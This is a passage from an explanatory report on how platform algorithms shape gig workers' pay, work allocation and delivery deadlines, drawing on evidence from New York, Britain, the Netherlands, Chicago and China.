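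Lyft's warning about demand has not come true so far. Uber and Lyft made 1.7 percent more trips in 2025 than in 2024, and 4.9 percent more in December than a year earlier. Passengers' average wait rose from 4.8 minutes in January 2025 to 5.4 a year later, though it stayed within the range seen since 2018. Fewer idle drivers would probably mean slightly longer waits, but Uber had also begun forwarding hundreds of thousands of Manhattan requests a month to yellow taxis, which makes the cause hard to isolate. The commission's report has no fare figures, so it can't show whether Lyft was right about prices.

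A company that wants fewer drivers can also permanently deactivate some of them. New York passed a law requiring just cause and advance notice for such deactivations, but a federal judge blocked it in July 2026 while Uber and Lyft challenge it in court, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (2026).

### The pay floor for delivery workers

New York has a separate pay floor for app couriers, in force since 2023, which charges apps more directly for waiting time. Seyfarth's *New York City Enacts Various Laws Regulating App-Based Delivery Platforms* (2026) describes two ways to comply at the rates then in force. An app could pay its couriers as a group at least $21.44 for every hour they were logged in, and pay each courier at least that rate for their own trip time. Or it could pay $35.73 for each hour spent on deliveries and nothing for waiting.

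The second method is the drivers' formula with utilization fixed at 60 percent, since 21.44 / 0.60 = 35.73. Which one is cheaper depends on how busy the couriers are:

| Share of logged-in time on deliveries | Cost per delivery hour, paying for all time | Cost per delivery hour, paying for deliveries only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $42.88 | $35.73 |
| 60% | $35.73 | $35.73 |
| 70% | $30.63 | $35.73 |

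An app that can keep its couriers busy more than 60 percent of the time saves money by paying for all their time, and the easiest way to keep them busy is to control who logs in. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that the apps replaced open access with scheduled shifts and sometimes locked couriers out of scheduling them. Uber blamed the law and told Streetsblog NYC (2024) that the city had predicted limits on access. Streetsblog NYC (2025) reports that city officials and labor economists say the law does not require any. Both are right, because an app could have kept access open by choosing the second pay method, but that might have cost it more.

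Couriers' hourly earnings rose from $11.72 in early 2023 to $19.26 a year later, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *New Report Shows Mayor Adams, Commissioner Mayuga Deliver for Delivery Workers* (2024). The minimum rate has since reached $22.13 an hour, and Lebowitz reports that apps have paid couriers around $2 billion more in total. Weekly orders have also risen by 700,000 since December 2023, to 3.3 million, according to the department's *Delivery App Report* (2026).

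Chamber of Progress, a policy group whose backers include Uber and DoorDash, accepts that earnings surged. But it calls a much smaller workforce the "central mechanism" behind the gain, Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports. The group has an interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. The hourly average would not reflect the lost work, because couriers who can no longer get a shift have no hours to count.

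The floor also works only if every company pays it. *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that Motoclick, which delivers for other businesses, admitted in court in July 2026 that it paid couriers nothing for time on call. Motoclick said over 90 percent of its revenue came from overflow orders for large apps such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, placed through a third-party marketplace when sending their own couriers made less economic sense. DoorDash and Uber both deny having a contract with Motoclick. Uber says restaurants may have hired it through middlemen without Uber's knowledge, and DoorDash says its terms forbid the practice. Whoever placed the orders, the waiting time moved to a company that did not pay for it. Motoclick puts its share of the city's deliveries at 2 percent.

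From January 2027, delivery apps in New York will have to give couriers a reason, notice and an appeal before barring them permanently. The apps will still be able to lock couriers out temporarily without explanation.

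## How work and pay are divided among drivers

New York's pay formula compensates drivers for waiting as a group, but two people who drive the same hours can still earn very different amounts. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, told Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* (2026) that he saw others earning more than he did and couldn't understand why. A driver's hourly earnings are the product of four quantities:

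offers per hour × share accepted × share that riders do not cancel × pay per trip

Suppose one driver receives 2.5 offers an hour, accepts 80 percent of them, completes 90 percent of the trips she accepts and earns $14 per completed trip. She makes $25.20 an hour. If each of these four quantities is 5 percent lower for a second driver, he makes $20.53 an hour, or about 19 percent less. This gap can arise without anyone intending it, and the two hourly totals don't show which quantities caused it.

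| Possible cause | What it changes | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Which trips a driver is offered, and how many | Drivers free at the same place and time |
| Pay setting | What a driver gets for a given trip | Offers to different drivers for the same trip |
| Drivers' own choices | Place, hours and offers accepted | The same driver in different places and hours |
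| Cancellations by riders | How many accepted trips go ahead | Canceled trips as well as completed ones |

The causes also affect one another. DiDi's match weights include the chance that a trip will be completed, so a driver whose riders have often canceled, perhaps because of long pickups, could get fewer offers later.

### Luck in a simulated city

In *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, Bokányi and Hannák (2019) simulated a fleet of identical drivers. Each worked a 40-hour week, took every trip they got and earned $2 per trip plus $1 per kilometer, minus fuel. The city was a square grid, with most requests beginning and ending near the center. For each request, the software looked for free cars within a kilometer and sent the nearest one. Riders gave up if it found none within five minutes.

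The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. At the lowest level of demand, the coefficient was 0.18 with 5 cars per square kilometer, 0.32 with 15 and 0.45 with 25. It would be 0.32 if half the drivers earned $360 a week and the other half $1,640. Countries, which include many different occupations, typically score between 0.2 and 0.4. When requested trips added up to 60 percent of the distance the fleet could drive, the coefficient fell to about 0.01.

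Differences in income between drivers were mostly due to luck. A car that drops off a rider near the center soon gets another request, while a car that ends up at the edge waits because closer cars take the next requests. With demand at 20 percent of capacity, a tenfold increase in both cars and requests nearly doubled the Gini coefficient. Average income changed by only about 3 percent, so a company that monitored only the average would have missed the rise in inequality.

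Drivers' choices also affected how much they earned and how equally earnings were divided. When most trips ran outward from the center, having every idle driver head back there nearly tripled average income and cut the Gini coefficient from 0.22 to 0.07. In cities where pickups and dropoffs were distributed the same way, this strategy left average income unchanged and made earnings less equal. A driver who doesn't know the citywide pattern of requests can't tell which situation applies.

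Bokányi and Hannák then changed the matching rule so that the software sent whichever free car within a kilometer had earned the least so far, instead of the nearest car. Incomes became more equal in every city layout. Average income did not fall, and it rose when trips ran outward, because the new rule gave more work to drivers stranded at the edge of the city.

They report no separate figure for company revenue. But drivers in the model keep the whole fare and pay only for fuel, so average income is a close substitute, and fairness did not lower it. This result depends partly on the setup, in which fuel costs 8 cents per kilometer and sending a more distant car is almost free. The comparison also used a fleet that had requests for only 40 percent of the distance it could drive. In a busy fleet, longer pickups would take time away from trips, as in the wild goose chase. Riders would probably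 wait longer as well, since a car needs 100 seconds to drive a kilometer in this city, and the income figures don't include this extra wait.

Bokányi and Hannák acknowledge that luck would even out over many weeks in their model. They chose a single week because drivers have weekly costs to meet. They also expect early differences between drivers to persist in real fleets if past results affect future work.

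### Priority for drivers who work long hours

*Driving the Drivers* (Chen, Luo and Yuan, 2024) studies an unnamed leading ride-hailing company in Asia that used drivers' past work to help decide who got new ride requests. Its app gave drivers points for time spent carrying riders, with more points at certain times of day, and added up the points from the last 30 days. When a rider requested a car, the system favored high scorers among the drivers within about three kilometers. Drivers could see the formula, their score and a message that a higher score meant higher priority.

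The transportation bureau of a city of about 11 million people supplied records of every completed trip in December 2018. The records covered 40,104 of the company's drivers and 4.2 million driver-hours. Chen and colleagues couldn't see the scores, so they sorted drivers by schedule. Drivers counted as "high-performing" if they worked at least two hours in a row at midday or at night on 8 or more of the month's 21 weekdays. Because the label describes schedules rather than driving quality, "committed" and "flexible" are clearer names for the two groups.

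| | Committed drivers | Flexible drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drivers | 59% | 41% |
| Hours worked in the month | 159 | 26 |
| Completed trips per hour | 1.90 | 1.76 |
| Minutes per hour waiting for a request | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| Hourly earnings, local currency | 50.4 | 46.5 |

Comparing drivers who worked in the same hour and the same districts, Chen and colleagues found that committed drivers earned about 8 percent more. They then tested other explanations:

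- **Place:** The two groups worked in much the same areas. Comparing drivers within the same square kilometer and quarter of an hour barely changed the gap.
- **Choosing trips:** Committed drivers canceled fewer trips than flexible drivers, so they were not earning more by dropping bad ones.
- **Speed:** Committed drivers drove 0.5 percent faster, which was worth at most 0.24 of the gap of about 3.8 in hourly earnings.
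- **Cancellations by riders:** Riders canceled 2.8 percent fewer of the committed drivers' orders. Chen and colleagues count this among the main sources of the gap, but it amounts to only about one order in 430.

That leaves matching as the most likely cause, since committed drivers received about 7 percent more trips per hour. The size of the effect is less certain. The detailed test of place covered only drivers who had also worked the hour before, and among them the gap was 2.7 rather than 3.9. Some of the original gap may come from people who had just logged on and were waiting for a first trip. The gap was 9.0 in another estimate, which used weather and air quality in drivers' hometowns to help isolate the effect of a committed schedule.

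The company gains because it can reward work in unpopular hours with priority in popular ones. Suppose plenty of drivers will work in the morning for 40 an hour but want 60 at lunchtime, when trips bring in only 50. The company could pay the extra 10 itself, or it could promise lunchtime drivers first choice of morning trips. The promise costs the company nothing if the extra 10 comes out of the earnings of people who drive only in the morning. The economist Nick Buchholz (2024), discussing *Driving the Drivers*, describes such a scheme as a way to "extract" the value workers place on flexibility.

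The score didn't use drivers' sex or birthplace, but it didn't affect all groups equally. Just under half of the women had committed schedules, compared with 59 percent of all drivers. People from outside the city made up 69 percent of committed drivers and 53 percent of flexible ones, so the rule tended to favor migrants over locals. Drivers' choices can produce similar gaps without any priority rule. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of American Uber drivers in which experience, work location and driving speed explained the entire pay gap between men and women.

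To see who gained from the priority rule, Chen and colleagues built a model of the market and replaced the rule with random assignment among nearby drivers. In the model, fewer people then work at unpopular times, and riders go without cars unless fares rise.

| Effect of random assignment | Fares stay the same | Company resets fares |
|---|---|---|
| Average fare | No change | +7.8% |
| Company revenue | −12.2% | −1.4% |
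| Benefit to riders | −12.2% | −1.4% |
| Benefit to all drivers | +0.1% | +0.5% |
| Drivers who stay committed | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| Drivers who stay flexible | +0.7% | +1.0% |
| Drivers who switch to flexible hours | +3.5% | +3.8% |
| Total benefit | −7.2% | −0.6% |

The figures for company revenue and riders are identical because of the demand curve that Chen and colleagues assumed, so they are not separate findings. Once the company can reset fares, the priority rule raises the total benefit by well under 1 percent. The rule worked by the company's standard but failed drivers who took the job to choose their own hours, because those who did so earned less per hour.

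### Earnings by neighborhood in Chicago

Outside researchers rarely get records that follow individual drivers. Chicago publishes details of every ride-hailing trip but removes anything that identifies the driver. In *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct drivers' days from these anonymous trips.

Their program starts with a random trip and looks for trips that begin within 15 minutes of its end and within a mile of its dropoff. It picks one of the best candidates at random, then repeats the search from that trip. This builds a chain of trips that represents one hypothetical driver. The chain ends when no trip fits, or after eight hours or 25 trips. The researchers did this for one week in August 2019 and one in August 2023, dropped chains with two trips or fewer, and grouped the rest by fares, places and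 times.

| Some of the 2023 groups | Payment per trip | Payment per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Many airport trips | $21.28 | $46.40 |
| Trips spread over the day | $17.08 | $33.44 |
| Many trips on the Northwest Side | $15.68 | $31.00 |
| Many trips on the South and Far Southeast Sides | $12.74 | $26.76 |

These figures are gross payments by passengers, including tips, fees and the company's share, before fuel and car costs. Drivers' net earnings were lower by an unknown amount. The paper's text once gives $12.74 as an hourly figure, but its table lists it as the payment per trip.

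Regional differences also grew. In 2019, passengers paid 7 to 13 percent more per hour of driving in central Chicago than on the Northwest Side, then the cheapest region. By 2023, they paid 30 to 40 percent more in the center than on the Far Southwest Side.

The regional fares come from real trips, but the evidence about drivers is much weaker. The program links only trips that are within a mile of each other, so its hypothetical drivers tend to stay in one area. If a real driver dropped someone on the South Side and went straight back downtown, the program would usually count that day as the work of two drivers. More than half of its original chains had two trips or fewer, which suggests that it often broke up real shifts. The method therefore probably exaggerates how much fare differences between neighborhoods carry over to drivers.

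It could also miss inequality from other sources. Dang and colleagues added the same 15-minute wait to every trip, so their hourly figures can't show whether some drivers wait longer than others. They suspect matching may reinforce the gaps between neighborhoods. But records of completed trips don't show whether drivers chose to work on the South Side, were sent there by the software, or turned down offers elsewhere.

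### Pay set trip by trip

Even drivers who do the same trips can earn different amounts if the company sets pay separately for each one. In Britain, Uber used to charge riders by time and distance and keep a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. The rider's price and the driver's pay now vary independently. On a £20 fare, a driver who would once have received £15 might get £10 or even £21.

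*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the change using more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. Data protection law entitles people to copies of the data companies hold about them, and the drivers requested theirs through Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that campaigns for gig workers. The BBC reports that Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, while the University of Oxford (2025) describes the study as a collaboration.

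The researchers calculated average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs, in two ways:

| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pickups and trips only | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Pay for active time therefore fell only slightly, and most of the drop came from longer waits. The figures imply that drivers spent about 60 percent of their available time on pickups and trips before the change and 53 percent after it. Dynamic pricing could have lengthened the waits if higher fares discouraged riders. But drivers at a workshop with the researchers blamed an influx of new drivers, which would have lengthened waits under the old pricing too.

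Uber's share of fares is more direct evidence about how pay is set. Its mean share stayed at 25 percent, but the median rose to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It also took a higher percentage of expensive fares, so its income could grow while its mean percentage stayed the same. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £30. At a flat 25 percent, Uber keeps £10 in total. If it takes 10 percent of the first fare and 40 percent of the second, the mean is still 25 percent, but Uber keeps £13.

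Binns and colleagues estimate that what Uber kept after paying drivers rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. The first figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the worst of the pandemic, so some of the increase may have other causes.

Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. Grouping drivers by whether their pay rose or fell makes some of the later gap inevitable. The drivers whose hourly pay rose had slightly higher acceptance rates, but the two groups did not clearly differ in experience or hours worked.

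The study also reports that pay became harder to predict, but this finding is less convincing. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested them on another year's, using a score on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 pay. But models trained on 2016 and 2017 trips scored 0.68 and 0.79 on 2023 pay, so it must have partly resembled pay under the old system. In February 2022, Uber changed how it recorded fares and commissions, which may have distorted the 2022 model.

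Binns and colleagues say their study design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. The drivers who volunteered for the study through a campaign group may have had more problems than most of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers.

The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber said it did not recognize the figures and that some claims were "totally false". Uber said that drivers see what a trip pays before accepting it, and that its average share over a week had been stable for several years. The study's unchanged mean is consistent with the claim about Uber's average share, but a stable average percentage is a poor guide to how much Uber keeps on expensive trips. GPA's *Uber drivers’ earnings cut after changes to ‘dynamic pricing’ algorithm* reports that Uber also said it guarantees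 every driver at least the national living wage. Binns and colleagues say that Uber pays only for pickups and trips, so the guarantee may leave out waiting time.

### The Dutch case over algorithmic pay

WIE International, a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, has since sued Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. The case concerns about 241,000 drivers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* (September 2026). It covers any driver who has completed an Uber trip since December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom.

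WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons in its collective action, argues that Uber breaks European data protection law by letting software alone set drivers' pay and assign their trips. It also says Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' data without a legal basis and sent the data to the United States without proper safeguards between 2021 and 2023. The foundation wants the court to stop the first two practices, have the data destroyed and award damages.

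For the damages claim, the consultancy Oxera made a preliminary estimate of lost earnings from a sample of drivers' records. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* gives the average loss for affected drivers as about £5,300 a year in Britain and €7,500 in the Netherlands. Those averages cover only the drivers who lost income, who made up 66.7 percent of the British sample and 48 percent of the Dutch sample. If the other British drivers had broken even, the average loss across the whole British sample would be about £3,560, and any gains among them would lower it further.

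Oxera's results are also hard to compare with the Oxford study's because the two use different starting points. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates the change to 2020, when Uber began fixing prices before each trip, while Binns and colleagues compare the years before and after February 2023.

The most disputed question is whether Uber personalizes pay. Drivers say Uber has offered the same job to different people at different rates, and they fear it is learning the lowest rate each of them will accept. Uber denies adjusting the price of a trip to individual drivers' behavior or using their record of accepting and rejecting trips to personalize offers. In 2023 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, spoke of better "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based partly on their behavior. That remark is about how trips are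 assigned, so it doesn't contradict Uber's denial about pay. But a driver could earn less because of past behavior if the system sent the better-paid trips to someone else.

The case is at an early stage. Uber rejected the allegations in September, before it had seen the claim, and Swissinfo reported in October that drivers were still challenging the algorithms. In August the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to deactivate drivers without adequate notice. Uber said it would appeal that decision, which doesn't settle whether Uber sets pay lawfully.

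Records of completed trips can't show whether Uber personalizes pay, because they contain only the offer that one driver accepted. Investigators would also need the offers that other drivers received for the same trip, the time of each offer, and each driver's distance from the rider. Differences in time or distance could explain different offers even if Uber didn't personalize pay.

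## Delivery deadlines for food couriers

A dispatch system can decide how long each job may take, as well as which worker gets it and what it pays. In 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of the deadlines set for food couriers, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. Freelance couriers told *Renwu* that they lost half the fee for an order that arrived even a minute late. They worked for Meituan, China's largest delivery platform, or for Ele.me, now called Taobao Flash Sale.

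Each order has two deadlines. The customer sees an expected arrival time, and the courier sees a later limit that decides whether the order counts as late. *Renwu* published a screenshot in which the customer's time was 19:12 and the courier's was 19:45. A customer can therefore complain about an order that is within the courier's limit.

### How a deadline can tighten itself

Software can use past deliveries to estimate how long a new one will take. But many couriers hurried to meet the deadlines for those past deliveries, and their faster times make the next deadline shorter.

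In this invented example, a delivery takes 34 minutes if the courier obeys every traffic rule. Each month, the system sets the deadline 4 minutes above the previous month's average delivery time. Couriers aim to arrive 6 minutes early in case a restaurant or elevator delays them.

| Month | Deadline | Average delivery | Spare time for a lawful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | 34 minutes | 6 minutes |
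| 2 | 38 minutes | 32 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 36 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 34 minutes | 28 minutes | None |
| 5 | 32 minutes | 26 minutes | 2 minutes late |

The deadline fell because couriers left themselves a larger margin than the system did, though nobody chose to cut it. If the system added 6 minutes instead of 4, the deadline would stay at 40 minutes. The system could also ignore every trip faster than 34 minutes, which would keep the deadline from falling below 38.

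Past delivery times are the wrong measure of how long a safe delivery takes, at least by the standards of couriers and other road users. The company sees only that deliveries get faster every month. The researcher Sun Ping, quoted in *Renwu*, calls couriers' rule-breaking an "inverse algorithm". *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms* (2021) objects that dispatch models are designed to serve customers or profit and leave out the risk couriers face in traffic. It proposes an algorithm that shortens couriers' waits in restaurants, so that they have less time to make up on the road.

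Couriers may also speed up to get more work. In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), four couriers believed that fast, punctual deliveries brought them more orders, and the study's data partly supported this. This competition could shorten delivery times even if the deadline never changed.

### Who shortened China's deadlines

The largest documented cuts to delivery times look like company decisions. A former Meituan station manager told *Renwu* that the company sent three "speed up" notices between 2016 and 2019. The longest time allowed for a 3-kilometer delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. A feedback loop would more likely remove a minute or two at a time. That could explain why one Ele.me courier's shortest limit for a 2-kilometer delivery in Beijing dropped from 32 minutes to 30 in October 2019.

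The manager's limit fell by 22 minutes in two years, while *Renwu* reports that the industry's average delivery time fell by 10 minutes in three. A deadline that only followed past delivery times should have stayed closer to them. The comparison is rough, because the average covers all distances and companies. People can also be part of the loop, since a manager who sees couriers beating a limit may decide to cut it.

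The companies had a financial reason to want faster deliveries. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reports that Meituan's spending on couriers in 2019 equaled 74.8 percent of its food-delivery revenue. Some of the speedup may have been harmless. 黃 (2020), in *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, a commentary by a Hong Kong accounting professor, attributes faster delivery to a growing supply of couriers and, more importantly, to machine learning that made dispatch more efficient.

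Caixin described the learned deadlines as a vicious cycle in 2020, but the best evidence for it came later, from Shanghai's market regulator. A reply to a city legislator, 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复* (2025), addresses public concern that traffic violations kept shortening the estimated times. It reports that platforms have removed orders involving violations, and orders with suspiciously short times, from the data their algorithms use. This implies that the data had included such orders, so the cycle probably operated. The reply doesn't give the number of orders removed or the minutes this added, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the decline in estimated times the cycle caused.

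### Crashes and traffic violations

Couriers said they routinely broke traffic rules. One in Shanghai told *Renwu* that he rode against traffic on almost every order, which saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every rule. Sometimes the app itself sent couriers the wrong way. One in Guizhou had a screenshot of Meituan's navigation directing him against traffic for nearly two kilometers, and a video blogger who tried the job found that the app gave her walking directions.

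Police figures show that crashes are common. In the first half of 2019, Shanghai recorded 325 crashes involving food and parcel couriers, with 5 deaths and 324 injuries, according to Caixin. Suzhou, a nearby city with 65,000 to 70,000 couriers, recorded more than 6,800 crashes and 65,300 violations in the first half of 2026, according to the state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻, *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著*, 2026). That is about one crash for every ten couriers in six months. Suzhou's total is about twenty times Shanghai's, so the two police forces almost certainly counted different things. Shanghai may have counted only crashes that hurt someone.

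None of these figures isolates the effect of deadlines. Someone who rides all day will have more crashes than an equally careful commuter. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving professional delivery e-bike riders* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing kinds of crashes. It found speeding and distracted riding more often in couriers' crashes than in other e-bike riders'. Deadlines could explain this, but so could pay per order, and journalists may pick the more dramatic crashes to report.

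### Looser limits and fewer fines

Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’* reports that both companies responded to *Renwu* within about a day. Ele.me said it would give couriers 5 or 10 extra minutes if the customer agreed, while Meituan promised all couriers an eight-minute buffer. One commenter on the social network Weibo predicted that couriers would use the extra time to take more orders.

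In July 2021, China's market regulator and six other agencies issued guidance that told platforms to use more moderate standards than the "strictest algorithm" and called for more relaxed deadlines, according to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). A moderate standard helps slower couriers, but it doesn't stop the feedback loop. In the invented example, the deadline already followed the average courier's delivery time, and it fell because the average courier sped up.

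That September, Meituan disclosed that it calculates four delivery-time estimates for each order and uses the longest. A machine-learning model produces one from the order's details and local supply and demand. The other three are "protection times" based on conditions in the city, the usual length of each step, and distance. Using the longest limits the loop, because a shrinking estimate no longer sets the deadline once another is longer. The distance estimate should stay the same when couriers speed, unless Meituan revises it, but the estimate based on the usual length of each step might shrink if it also comes from past deliveries.

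Meituan's disclosure did not show how couriers behaved afterward. In November 2021, *Battle the algorithms* (Seow and Zhang, 2021) quoted a courier named Zhuang, who said that speeding through red lights was often the only way to finish on time and that he would otherwise lose half his earnings.

Meituan also said in 2021 that it would show customers an arrival window instead of an exact minute. By May 2025, the Shanghai regulator was reporting that platforms had adopted such windows. A window may delay the first complaint, but it gives the courier more time only if the company also extends the courier's deadline. The regulator gives no figures on whether riding became safer.

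Shanghai has a minimum deadline too. *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), another reply from 上海市市场监督管理局, describes a 2023 industry code that calls for at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 kilometers and 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5. Platforms set their shortest limit at 30 minutes to comply. This minimum stops the loop, but only at a level that *Renwu* had already reported as an example of shrinking deadlines. Around October 2019, a Meituan courier in Chongqing began to see a maximum of 30 minutes for any delivery within 3 kilometers.

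Under a voluntary national standard issued in December 2025, platforms should assume that e-bikes average no more than 15 kilometers an hour. At that speed, a 3-kilometer ride takes 12 minutes. That leaves 18 minutes of a 30-minute deadline for waiting at the restaurant, taking the elevator and reaching the customer's door, and a slow kitchen could use up all 18.

Platforms also changed the penalties for lateness. Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025) reports that they were replacing fines with points. In January 2026, regulators issued a "negative list" of practices that service platforms' algorithms should avoid. The official newspaper Workers' Daily reports that platforms have since largely stopped deducting pay for late orders (卢, *“算法向善”照进现实，骑手跑单更加从容*, 2026).

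How much this helps couriers depends on what happens to those with low scores. Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) says in *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026) that Meituan scores couriers separately for activity, service, contribution and safety, and that the safety score, which reflects violations and crashes, has the most influence on which orders they receive. If so, couriers now lose work for riding dangerously, which they did not when only lateness counted. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai initiates courier safety code to rein in traffic violations* (2025) describes the city's own scheme, which color-codes each courier's record and can suspend those marked red. Like Meituan's scores, the code doesn't give couriers more time to make deliveries.

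Limits on working hours have been weak. *外卖骑手收入与工作强度如何平衡* (2024) reports on a Meituan trial that reminded couriers to rest after 8 hours of deliveries and logged them off after 12. By Meituan's count, only 0.18 percent of couriers triggered the forced rest. A courier in Nanjing with six years' experience said the limit had hardly affected him or the couriers around him. Rest is the omitted attribute in the earlier courier example, and the theorem predicts that software will push it down to whatever minimum exists. A minimum that affects so few couriers protects very little rest. Taobao Flash Sale logs couriers off for 20 minutes after 11 hours of continuous deliveries, according to Shanghai's regulator.

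### Stopping the clock at red lights

On July 31, 2026, Suzhou began a trial that extends couriers' deadlines by the time they spend waiting at red lights, starting with Meituan at 1,100 junctions. Wuxi followed on August 17 with all 4,253 of its junctions with traffic lights, and parts of Beijing also joined. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) reports that Meituan expects to cover more than a million couriers by the end of the year.

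The traffic police send live signal data to the platform, which combines it with the courier's location, direction and route. If the courier has stopped at a red light, the app records the wait and extends the limit:

new limit = original limit + recorded time at red lights

The extra time applies to every order the courier is carrying. 央视新闻 followed a Suzhou courier, Chen Dan, who waited 2 minutes and 9 seconds at traffic lights during one order. That wait also counted toward her next order, which received 4 extra minutes.

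Meituan's original estimates already included an average allowance for red lights. *红灯停表之后，外卖平台还要从哪里抢时间？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, argues that the trial mainly changes who bears the error in that allowance. If the estimate allowed 40 seconds for a light and the courier waited 100, the courier lost the other 60. If Meituan now adds the full 100 seconds and keeps the old allowance, the courier gains 40 seconds. Meituan could later take back that gain by shortening the original estimate, and the app would still show the same 100 seconds added.

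Reports conflict on whether the trial changes the delivery estimate customers see. Meituan's project manager told 韩 (2026), in *骑手不需再为等灯延时买单*, that it changes only the courier's time limit, but Sixth Tone reported that the customer's estimate would adjust in real time. If it doesn't, customers may keep pressing couriers who are still within their own time limit. Meituan is considering telling customers when a courier is waiting at a light.

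| Measure | Early result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers running red lights, urban Suzhou | Down 27.5% | Suzhou police |
| Crashes involving couriers, urban Suzhou | Down 12.4% | Suzhou police |
| Rate of red-light running, one Suzhou station | Down 20.9% | Workers' Daily, original source not given |
| Average time added per order, Suzhou | About 2 minutes | Meituan, after two weeks |
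| Average time added per order, Suzhou | 71 seconds | Workers' Daily, original source not given |

The police figures are the only ones here that clearly come from outside the company, although the police helped run the trial. They compare nearly a month of the trial with an equally long period before it. Without a similar city that had no trial for comparison, it is hard to rule out the effects of changes in weather, order volume or policing. Suzhou was also introducing rewards for couriers with no violations, such as phone credit and free medical checkups (李 and 杨, 2026, *关注新就业群体丨“不用再闯了”，“红灯停表”让骑手守法不必超时*). The fall in violations is encouraging, but the longer deadlines may not explain all of it.

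Couriers who spoke to state media mostly liked the change. Li Xincang, who has delivered in the same part of Beijing for ten years, had gained seven or eight minutes by early afternoon on the day 北京日报 interviewed him for *“红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏”* (2026). He said he no longer had to run up stairs. But the feature works only with Meituan's navigation open, and many experienced couriers don't use it because they know the roads. Meituan says it needs the navigation data to confirm that a courier is really waiting at a light. Li also said the company tracks violations, requires repeat offenders to attend training and limits their orders, so fear of losing work could be another reason couriers stop at red lights. A JD courier told the newspaper that his platform also forgives the first seven minutes of lateness, so some penalties evidently remain.

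The added time may be small compared with the time couriers lose at red lights. 北京青年报's *“红灯停表”是算法向善的有益探索* (2026) cites one courier's estimate that stopping at every light on a 3-kilometer trip at rush hour takes five or six minutes. The Suzhou averages are far lower, perhaps because they include quieter hours and shorter trips, or because the app doesn't record some waits.

Another worry is that the dispatch system will fill the extra time with more orders. A freelance courier quoted by 虎嗅网 carries four orders per trip and fears that the number will rise to six or seven. A dispatch system can add an order only if the courier is likely to finish all of them on time. Suppose a courier has 2 spare minutes and another stop would take 4. The system should not add the order, but with 2 more minutes on each deadline it could, and the courier would have no spare time left. The app records each wait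 only as it happens, but software could learn to predict the extension.

Meituan said that some Suzhou couriers took more orders during the trial. That could mean better-planned trips or more work per trip. Outsiders would need to know how many orders each courier carries at once, how many they complete per hour, and how much they earn to tell which. According to the commentary, Meituan has not released the first two figures. The January rules call for a cap on simultaneous orders, which would help if companies enforced it. The station manager in *Renwu* described a cap of 12 that staff could manually raise to as many as 26.

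Besides waiting at red lights, couriers lose time to slow kitchens, locked gates and crowded elevators, and may try to make it up on the road. A company that allows for all these delays could lose customers to a faster rival, so officials have good reason to include every platform in the trial.

Platforms now tell couriers more about the rules. In 2020, the companies refused to discuss their algorithms with *Renwu*. Meituan has since explained its algorithms, including how it assigns orders and sets pay and penalties, in 11 rounds of disclosures, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Government guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to hear from unions and worker representatives when they change delivery-time estimates. But a courier who knows the rules still can't check whether the original estimate has shrunk, because that takes records of many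 similar orders over time.

### Ten-minute delivery in India

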